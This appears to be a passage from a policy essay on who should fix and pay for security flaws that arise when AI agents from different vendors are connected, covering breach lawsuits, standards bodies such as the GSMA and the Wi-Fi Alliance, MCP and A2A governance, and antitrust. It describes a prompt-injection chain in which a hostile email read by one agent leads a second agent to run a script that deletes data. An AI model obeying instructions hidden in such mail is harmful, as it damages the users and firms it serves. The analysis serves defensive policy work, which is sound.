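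Salesforce accepted valid tokens, as it was designed to. But Drift was supposed to keep its tokens safe, so this was not an interaction flaw under the conformity condition. The theft still raises the same question of who pays, because the people whose data was stolen often had no contract with Salesloft or Salesforce.

A proposed class action in federal court in Georgia named both Salesloft and AppFolio, another software company (Caulder, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, 2025). Salesforce faced at least 14 suits in northern California by September 2025 (Security Boulevard, *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps*, 2025). The plaintiffs argued that Salesforce should have protected its platform better. Some also sued companies that used the platform, including TransUnion, Allianz Life, Farmers Insurance, Workday and Pandora.

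Some of these suits don't concern Drift. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) describes allegations that, during 2025, thieves also tricked people into giving them access to databases that Allianz Life, Farmers and others kept at Salesforce. News accounts often combine the two series of breaches. For example, MLex's *Salesforce* gives a total of more than 700 affected businesses but dates the breach to 28 July, before the token theft.

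The panel that decides whether to combine similar federal cases refused to merge most of the suits over the databases. Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) quotes the panel's explanation that most complaints didn't mention Salesforce, "let alone allege that a common vulnerability" in its platform was crucial. Many plaintiffs had evidently sued the company that held their data and not its vendor, Salesforce.

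Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026) reports that a judge combined 13 suits against Salesforce in January 2026. On 22 May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the combined complaint. The docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) lists a hearing for 29 October. A ruling for the plaintiffs on this motion would allow the case to continue but wouldn't establish that Salesforce was at fault.

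A case against the cloud company Snowflake suggests how such arguments may develop. Thieves took data belonging to at least 165 organisations from Snowflake. Consumers argued that the breach wouldn't have happened if Snowflake's customers had used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that a federal court let the consumers' case continue because they had shown enough harm to sue. The customers' choice of settings did not end the case at that point, but the court had not yet decided who was to blame.

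By contrast, two of the organisations that consumers sued after an attack on the file-transfer product MOVEit won dismissals in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026), the plaintiffs couldn't plausibly connect their harm to the breach because they had filed before the thieves published any stolen data. Someone harmed through two connected agents would also have to link their harm to the breach, and then trace it through both products.

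### A firm and a home user with the same flaw

Suppose a firm and a home user have each connected agents A and B, and both receive the same hostile email. At the firm, the script deletes order records and stops sales for a week, which costs €200,000. On the home user's laptop, it copies a bank password and deletes family photographs that cost €400 to recover.

| Loss | Claim under the EU directive? | Claim in American tort law? |
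|---|---|---|
| Firm's lost sales | No, because the firm is not a natural person and the loss is financial | Probably not, because of the economic loss rule |
| Firm's deleted records | No, because they are professional data | Uncertain, because courts differ on whether data is property |
| Home user's deleted photographs | Yes, if A or B was defective and the new law applies | Possibly, but a separate lawsuit would cost more than €400 |
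| Home user's copied password | Not for the leak alone | Possibly in negligence, if the user can prove resulting harm |

In Europe the home user could claim the €400 from either vendor if both products were defective. The vendors could respond that the user was careless to connect the agents or switch off their approval prompts. That argument would be weaker if the vendors had advertised the combination and the prompts gave no hint that a stranger's mail could trigger a script.

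The firm lost much more and has a weaker claim. Its best chance of recovering money is through its contracts. If it pays A's vendor €12,000 a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the firm could recover at most 6% of its lost sales from that vendor. It might get nothing if the contract excludes harm involving third-party products. Insurance could cover some of the rest if the firm's policy includes attacks through connected agents.

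This affects whether the flaw gets fixed as well as who gets compensated. Suppose 95 of the original 100 in harm falls on businesses that can't recover it, and 5 falls on consumers who can. Even if a court correctly identifies A's vendor as the least-cost avoider and makes it pay every valid claim, the vendor owes only 5. The fix costs 10, so the vendor saves money by leaving the flaw in place.

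## Could a standards or industry body take ownership?

In the mail example, agent A's vendor saves money by leaving the flaw in place, because most of the harmed firms cannot recover their losses in court. An organisation that both vendors belonged to could change that incentive without a lawsuit. Makers of phone chips and wireless equipment already need certificates or logos from industry bodies, which can withhold them.

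### What a body would need

To own interaction flaws, a standards or industry body would need a way to receive reports, authority to change the specification, a way to make vendors comply, and funding.

The channel has to accept flaws that belong to no single product. ETSI's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* comes close, inviting reports of vulnerabilities caused by "errors, omissions or ambiguities" in the European telecoms standards ETSI writes. Suppose A and B communicate through a standard that never specifies who must check where a task came from. A finder could report that omission without first proving that either vendor was at fault. The *Vulnerability Disclosure and Mitigation Process* (2020) of GlobalPlatform, a standards body for secure chips, also covers reports about its reference code, the sample software that shows developers how to apply a standard.

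According to ETSI's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)*, the responsible technical group discusses each report at a committee-wide meeting, accepts or rejects it, and tells the finder the outcome. ETSI aims to resolve valid reports within 90 days. Discussing reports at these meetings makes a leak more likely, because everyone there learns of the flaw before a fix exists.

A body that controls the specification could settle who should have done the checking. It could require A to mark tasks that outside text has influenced, or require B to ask a person before running code. A vendor that ignored the rule could no longer answer that its product works as designed, because the design would violate the standard. But a rule alone may change little. Mail servers accepted irregular message endings for 15 years after a standard forbade them, so the body would also need a way to make vendors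 comply.

A standards or industry body's funding covers the people who assess reports, write rules and test products, but is unlikely to cover the harm a flaw causes. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, expressly disclaims liability for its disclosure programme. Even a well-equipped body would therefore take responsibility for handling reports and for part of the fix, and leave the losses to be settled through courts, contracts and insurance.

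### How the GSMA handles flaws in mobile standards

The GSMA's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) programme*, which dates from 2017, lets researchers report flaws that affect the mobile industry as a whole, mainly those in open standards. Researchers must report a flaw in one company's product to that company. Slides from GSMA (2022) list the login standard OAuth among the technologies the programme covers, although the GSMA does not control it. For such standards, the GSMA works with the responsible protocol body.

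A panel of experts from member companies assesses each report and suggests remedies. By June 2025, the GSMA had considered more than 100 reports and credited 53 with improving the industry's security (GSMA, 2025). That is about one report a month, which a panel of people with other jobs can manage. An AI body might receive far more, especially if researchers use AI to look for flaws. Participants at the GSMA's June 2026 meeting discussed how AI may change both the reports and how they are handled (GSMA, *Strengthening Mobile Security Through Collaboration*, 2026).

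The programme also gives flaws its own numbers. SC Media reports that the GSMA assigned CVD-2024-0096 to an attack that researchers in Singapore had developed against 5G phones. A similar body for agents could number a flaw between two products without waiting for either vendor to request a CVE ID.

### The eSIM case

A 2025 case shows what the GSMA can do when companies disagree about the cause of a flaw. An *eSIM* is a mobile subscription in the form of software, which the user downloads to a chip in the phone. The research lab Security Explorations broke into a chip that ran software from a company called Kigen. The attack combined two weaknesses:

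- The GSMA's specification for a *test profile*, a dummy subscription for testing devices, contained published keys. Anyone who knew them could install a small program on a chip where the test profile was active.
- Kigen's software did not properly check that such a program's instructions were valid. A malicious program could therefore read secrets elsewhere on the chip.

Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how researchers extracted the key behind the chip's GSMA certificate and used it to download, in readable form, subscriptions they had bought from AT&T, Vodafone and other operators. Their demonstration needed physical access to the chip, though they think an attacker who knew the keys might be able to do the same remotely.

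The companies disagreed about the cause. Kigen's bulletin presented the problem as a vulnerability in the GSMA's test profile. Security Explorations replied that the published keys only provided access, and that the underlying fault was in the chip's version of Java Card, Oracle's technology for running small programs on such chips. The lab had reported similar faults to Oracle in 2019, and Oracle had treated them as mere "security concerns". When the lab sent related findings to Samsung, the company replied that installing a program through an authenticated test profile was "working as intended", according to Security Explorations' *Samsung eUICC reports evaluation*.

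This comes close to an interaction flaw. Either secret keys or a proper check of the program would have blocked the demonstrated attack. No GSMA eSIM specification required the check, so the chip and the test profile could both comply on paper. But the Java Card specification requires programs to pass such a check before they run, so it is doubtful that the case meets the conformity condition.

The report was technically outside the disclosure programme, partly because the Java Card faults were old. The GSMA closed the case in that programme and referred it to its eSIM group, which could act on the specification. The revised test profile came out on 18 June 2025, 72 days after Security Explorations notified the GSMA. Infosecurity Magazine's *IoT Devices at Risk Due to eSIM Flaw in Kigen eUICC Cards* reports that the new version blocks the installation of programs and uses random keys where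 a customer asks for that function. Kigen also patched its software.

A week later, GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) divided the remaining work among the companies involved:

| Who | What the GSMA recommends |
|---|---|
| Owners of profiles, such as mobile operators | Keep installation keys secret and install only programs that have passed the check |
| Chip makers | Protect chips against harmful programs from other companies |
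| Device makers | Remove the old test profile from phones on sale and keep users out of test mode |
| Program developers | Check their programs and follow the industry's guidelines |
| Operators of download servers | Tell profile owners that every program must pass the check |

The GSMA could do this without getting any company to accept sole blame. No organisation can do the same for agents A and B, because none has an accepted right to instruct both vendors and the firm.

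The GSMA can also enforce its rules. A chip maker must meet its requirements to get the certificate that download servers use to recognise a genuine chip, and the GSMA can revoke that certificate later. In Security Explorations' *GSMA inquiry around eUICC / eSA certification scheme*, GSMA staff explain that chip makers themselves pay the laboratories and certifiers. Certification had not prevented this attack, because the flaws were outside the scheme's scope, which the GSMA said it was reconsidering. A certificate for agents would have the same limit, since laboratories can test only for the dangers written into the scheme.

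The handling was also less public than an ordinary disclosure. Kigen chose not to request a CVE ID, saying it had told more than 100 organisations directly and hundreds more through the GSMA. In July a seller of eSIM cards told Security Explorations that its cards were unaffected. The lab tested one the next day and found the Java Card faults, and the seller then announced that some of its cards were affected. A public record listing product versions might have prevented the mistake. Kigen also would not give the lab its patch, so the people who had found the flaw could not check the repair.

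### What ICASI and the Wi-Fi Alliance could do

For Wi-Fi, different organisations hold these powers. The IEEE, an association of engineers, writes the technical standard, while the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group, tests products and licenses the logo. From 2008, large technology vendors could also coordinate their responses to security flaws through the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI).

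In *FragAttacks* (2021), Mathy Vanhoef describes a disclosure that ICASI and the Wi-Fi Alliance supervised. Vanhoef had found three flaws in the Wi-Fi standard and a series of common programming mistakes. His experiments suggested that every Wi-Fi product had at least one of these problems.

The vendors spent nine months preparing updates. They agreed to use one CVE ID for each common mistake across all affected products, instead of the usual separate IDs, so that a customer could ask any vendor about the same ID. The Record's *WiFi devices going back to 1997 vulnerable to new Frag Attacks* reports that the Alliance also worked to correct its standard and guidelines during those months.

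About a week before the planned announcement on 9 March 2021, Vanhoef, ICASI and the Alliance agreed to wait another two months because many patches were not ready and they had seen no sign of a leak. Microsoft had already committed to releasing some of its patches in March, so it released them without explaining the flaws. The group watched for leaks, ready to publish at once if one occurred, and announced the flaws on 11 May.

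IEEE members noticed one of the flaws in 2007, while they were writing the rules for bundling several small Wi-Fi messages into one. A marker tells the receiver to unpack the bundle, and an attacker could change the marker because nothing protected it. Many products already followed the draft rules, so the IEEE made protection optional. It works only when devices support it and announce that they do, and none of the devices that Vanhoef tested in 2020 supported it.

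The same could happen to a field in A2A showing that outside text had influenced a task. Neither vendor would gain much by acting alone, because the field is only useful if A fills it in and B reads it. A certification body can solve this by requiring both. The Wi-Fi Alliance did something similar after Vanhoef's earlier KRACK attacks became public in 2017, when it began to test for that weakness before certifying products.

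ICASI could bring competitors together and help them agree on a date, but it controlled no standard and could not withhold a logo. It could work only with vendors that wanted to cooperate, and A's vendor might not want to. ICASI became part of FIRST on 28 May 2021, 17 days after the Wi-Fi announcement. Help Net Security's *ICASI integrates into FIRST PSIRT SIG to enhance the incident response industry* (2021) lists broader global participation as one aim of the merger.

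### Bluetooth has a certificate and the IETF does not

The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG) holds powers that are split between separate bodies for Wi-Fi. It writes the standard and owns the Bluetooth name, which a company may use on a product only if the company joins the SIG and the product qualifies. In 2019 researchers published the KNOB attack, in which an intruder makes two devices agree on an encryption key only one byte long. The devices were following the standard, which allowed keys that short. The SIG changed the standard to recommend at least seven bytes and added a test for this to its qualification programme. Devices already in use still depended on their makers for updates.

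The IETF can change a standard, but it has no certificate to withhold from vendors that ignore the change. Its fix for the OAuth mix-up attack took six years to publish, and many login libraries were slow to adopt it. Anyone can take part in the IETF's work, and a volunteer can implement its protocols without paying a fee or asking permission, which is an advantage for agents. But if the IETF wrote the rule for A and B, it could do little to make the vendors adopt it.

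### The AI bodies

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025. Its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, pay it fees. The foundation's board controls the budget, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical work, including the specification.

MCP's maintainers also accept security reports, but they treat many dangers as the responsibility of whoever builds the application, as they did in the dispute over start-up commands. A finder who reported the calendar attack on Claude Desktop would probably get a similar answer. The foundation would also have trouble forcing a vendor to comply, because MCP is an open standard that anyone can use without joining the foundation.

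Similarly, A2A's steering committee can revise the protocol, but companies can build on it without the committee's approval. In the mail example, the mail might reach A through MCP while the task goes to B through A2A. A complete record of where the task came from would then need matching rules in both standards. The Linux Foundation hosts both projects, so it is well placed to bring their maintainers together.

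Several other organisations mainly offer advice. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. The list includes insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. It helps developers recognise an interaction flaw but does not assign responsibility for repairing one. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also publishes guidance on agents, and the US National Security Agency issued guidance on MCP in May 2026. NIST has asked companies and researchers for information about securing agents. It can write a standard but cannot order private companies to follow it, although government buyers could require it in their contracts.

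The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites the NSA's guidance in noting that MCP's controls depend on careful implementation as well as on the protocol itself. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users. It gives useful advice to each group but offers no channel for reports. In the mail example, every party could agree that they shared responsibility and still wait for another to act.

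The brief also discusses a rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. This rule can fail when people connect agents. Suppose agent A reads strangers' mail and the firm's private messages but can't send anything out, while agent B can reach private files and the internet but never reads strangers' text. Each agent passes because it has only two of the three abilities, but the connected pair has all three. The rule would protect the firm only if someone applied it to everything that can exchange messages, taken together, and neither vendor can see the whole arrangement.

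Scored on the four requirements, the bodies compare as follows:

| Body | Takes reports about products in combination? | Can change a standard? | Can make vendors comply? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA | Yes, if a shared mobile standard is involved | Yes, for eSIM | Yes, through certificates | Members, while chip makers pay for evaluation |
| Wi-Fi Alliance | Yes, if the problem concerns Wi-Fi | In part, because the IEEE writes the main standard | Yes, through its logo | Members |
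| Bluetooth SIG | Yes, if the problem concerns the Bluetooth standard | Yes | Yes, through its name | Members |
| IETF | Yes, if the problem concerns one of its protocols | Yes | No | Participants' employers, sponsors and donors |
| ICASI, until 2021 | Yes, if its members were willing | No | No | Members |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Probably only if MCP itself is at fault | Yes, through MCP's maintainers | No | Members |
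| A2A project | Probably only if A2A itself is at fault | Yes | No | The Linux Foundation and participating companies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its brief offers no channel | No | No | Members |
| OWASP, Coalition for Secure AI, NIST and NSA | Mainly publish advice | Not MCP or A2A | No, except through government purchasing | Members, donors or taxpayers |

The Agentic AI Foundation is the strongest candidate among AI bodies because it lacks only a broader reporting channel and a means of enforcement. A certification mark could supply both. To earn it, a vendor might have to accept reports of flaws that appear when its product is combined with others, and make the product ask a person for approval before text from a stranger can cause code to run. Corporate buyers and tool marketplaces could then require the mark.

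Certification would still be imprecise. Franco and Gershenson's proof about lists of approved products means that a certifier would have to reject some harmless designs or let some dangerous pairs through. Requiring every code-running agent to ask for approval, for example, would be the stricter choice, since it would also interrupt firms whose agents never read mail from strangers.

### A framework for agents from different organisations

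An Australian government department commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to examine these problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, sorts systems into three tiers by how much governance the organisations running the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may run agents under an agreement, or agents may interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet with no common rules.

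Deployers should first identify their tier, then choose suitable controls, decide whether to deploy the system at all, and keep monitoring it. They also need to recognise which dangers they cannot control alone. The framework offers a range of possible controls but prescribes none.

Its ideas for the middle tier are the most relevant to an industry body. The organisations would sign an agreement that defines terms such as "authorise payment", so that two agents cannot interpret the same instruction differently. They would test their agents together, including with one deliberately compromised, and tell each other about failures. They would agree in advance how to respond to a data leak and settle disputes. The contract would give them a means of enforcement that the IETF lacks, though only against signatories.

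Technical measures would also support the agreement. Suppose A belongs to a supplier and B to its customer. A's log records a stranger's mail and a task sent to B, and B's log records a valid order from A. An investigator couldn't tell from either log alone that a stranger caused the script to run. If both companies use a shared identity system and sign their records, the investigator can join the logs and have some assurance that nobody altered them. The framework also suggests tracking where data came from as it passes between agents, which could warn B before it runs the script.

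But the framework sorts systems by who runs the agents, not who makes them. In the original mail example, one firm runs both A and B, so the system falls into the simplest tier, where the framework assigns governance of the whole system to the deployer. The firm can restrict permissions, add an approval step or disconnect the agents, but it cannot rewrite either product and may not know that the combination is dangerous. Gradient Institute acknowledges that buying agents from specialist suppliers raises questions about supplier risk, but its tiers do not distinguish a firm that built both agents from one that bought them.

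The framework advises deployers to treat every unfamiliar agent on the open internet as untrusted and to limit what their own agents can spend or do there. Many operators would have to act together against some dangers, for example by halting their systems when a malicious instruction spreads between them. Gradient Institute finds that the operators have "neither the convening forum nor the legal cover" for this.

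There may still be time to create such a body. Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, apart from coding agents that start their own helpers. It argues that shared infrastructure would be cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on incompatible arrangements. But the sample was small and selective, and employees may connect agents without telling anyone.

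### Would the largest members control it?

Companies that fund a standards body and supply its experts may steer it towards rules that suit them. In a standards body for AI agents, they could define most interaction flaws as the deployer's mistake. A vendor might also vote against a rule that restricts agents from finding each other automatically if its customers value that feature.

Companies may recruit voters to sway a standards body's decision. In 1980, a US fire-safety association was to vote on allowing plastic pipes for wiring in its model electrical code. Makers of steel pipes and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the steel-pipe makers were not immune from antitrust law for what they had done.

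GSMA panel members sit as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. This is a weak safeguard against conflicts of interest, since their employers still pay them. Excluding vendors would be worse, because they know their products best. Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) notes that the company contributed its approach to the revised test profile, even though a dispute over its own software had prompted the revision. Kigen's knowledge was useful, but the company also had an interest in a solution that emphasised the profile. A fairer body would give votes to deployers and independent researchers, and publish its reasons whenever it rejected a report.

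### Would it be too slow?

Standards bodies have a reputation for being slow, and the OAuth repair, which took six years, supports it. But the eSIM test profile was revised in 72 days, which shows that they can move faster when a suitable group already exists and the change is small. MCP's maintainers also revise their specification often.

Vendors usually take longer to adopt a standard than a body takes to write it. For at least another year, products may keep features that MCP has retired, and some vendors may never update. A body can reduce the delay by issuing advice before it finishes the standard. The GSMA did this in the eSIM case, describing its note as a first set of recommendations for existing products while work on the specifications continued. Deployers can act on such advice at once, for instance by disconnecting A from B until the vendors implement the new rule.

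### What about vendors that never join?

The calendar attack on Claude Desktop used an extension from an independent developer. Such developers may have no reason to join an industry body, and volunteers may be unable to afford certification. A body of large companies could therefore write good rules that don't cover many of the tools in use.

The body could reach these developers through marketplaces. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that direct users to collections of vetted tools. If a marketplace required every tool it listed to pass the body's tests, the rule would cover developers who had never joined the body. The body could test open-source tools for free and recover the cost from its largest members. Users can usually install tools from elsewhere, so the agent would still need to warn them about an uncertified tool or restrict what the tool could do.

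### Would antitrust law allow it?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a body in which rival AI companies decide how their products may work would attract antitrust scrutiny. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

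The suit concerns an alleged agreement to slow development, which is quite different from an agreement to repair a flaw. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Existing bodies also take precautions. For example, GSMA's (2020) rulebook for its disclosure programme states that it complies with the association's antitrust policy.

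Certification carries more risk than sharing information, because a body could use it to exclude a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas burner maker alleged that an industry association had denied it a seal of approval and that member utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. It also alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that competitors influenced them. The US Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. An agent vendor could make a similar complaint if a body run by its competitors denied it a certification that every marketplace required.

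A formal exemption would remove some of this risk, but it could protect companies that used safety as an excuse to limit competition. Guidance may be enough for a body of this kind. Regulators could confirm that competitors may exchange details of a flaw, agree on a disclosure date and adopt a common test, as long as they do not discuss prices or product plans.

The wording of the body's rules would matter too. If A's and B's vendors agreed to stop letting agents pass tasks to each other, customers would lose a feature the two companies might have competed on. If the body instead required only that mail from a stranger never cause code to run without approval, each vendor could find its own way to comply. The body could then publish the test and offer it to non-members on the same terms as members, which would make it harder for a rejected company to argue that its competitors had written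 the rule to keep it out.
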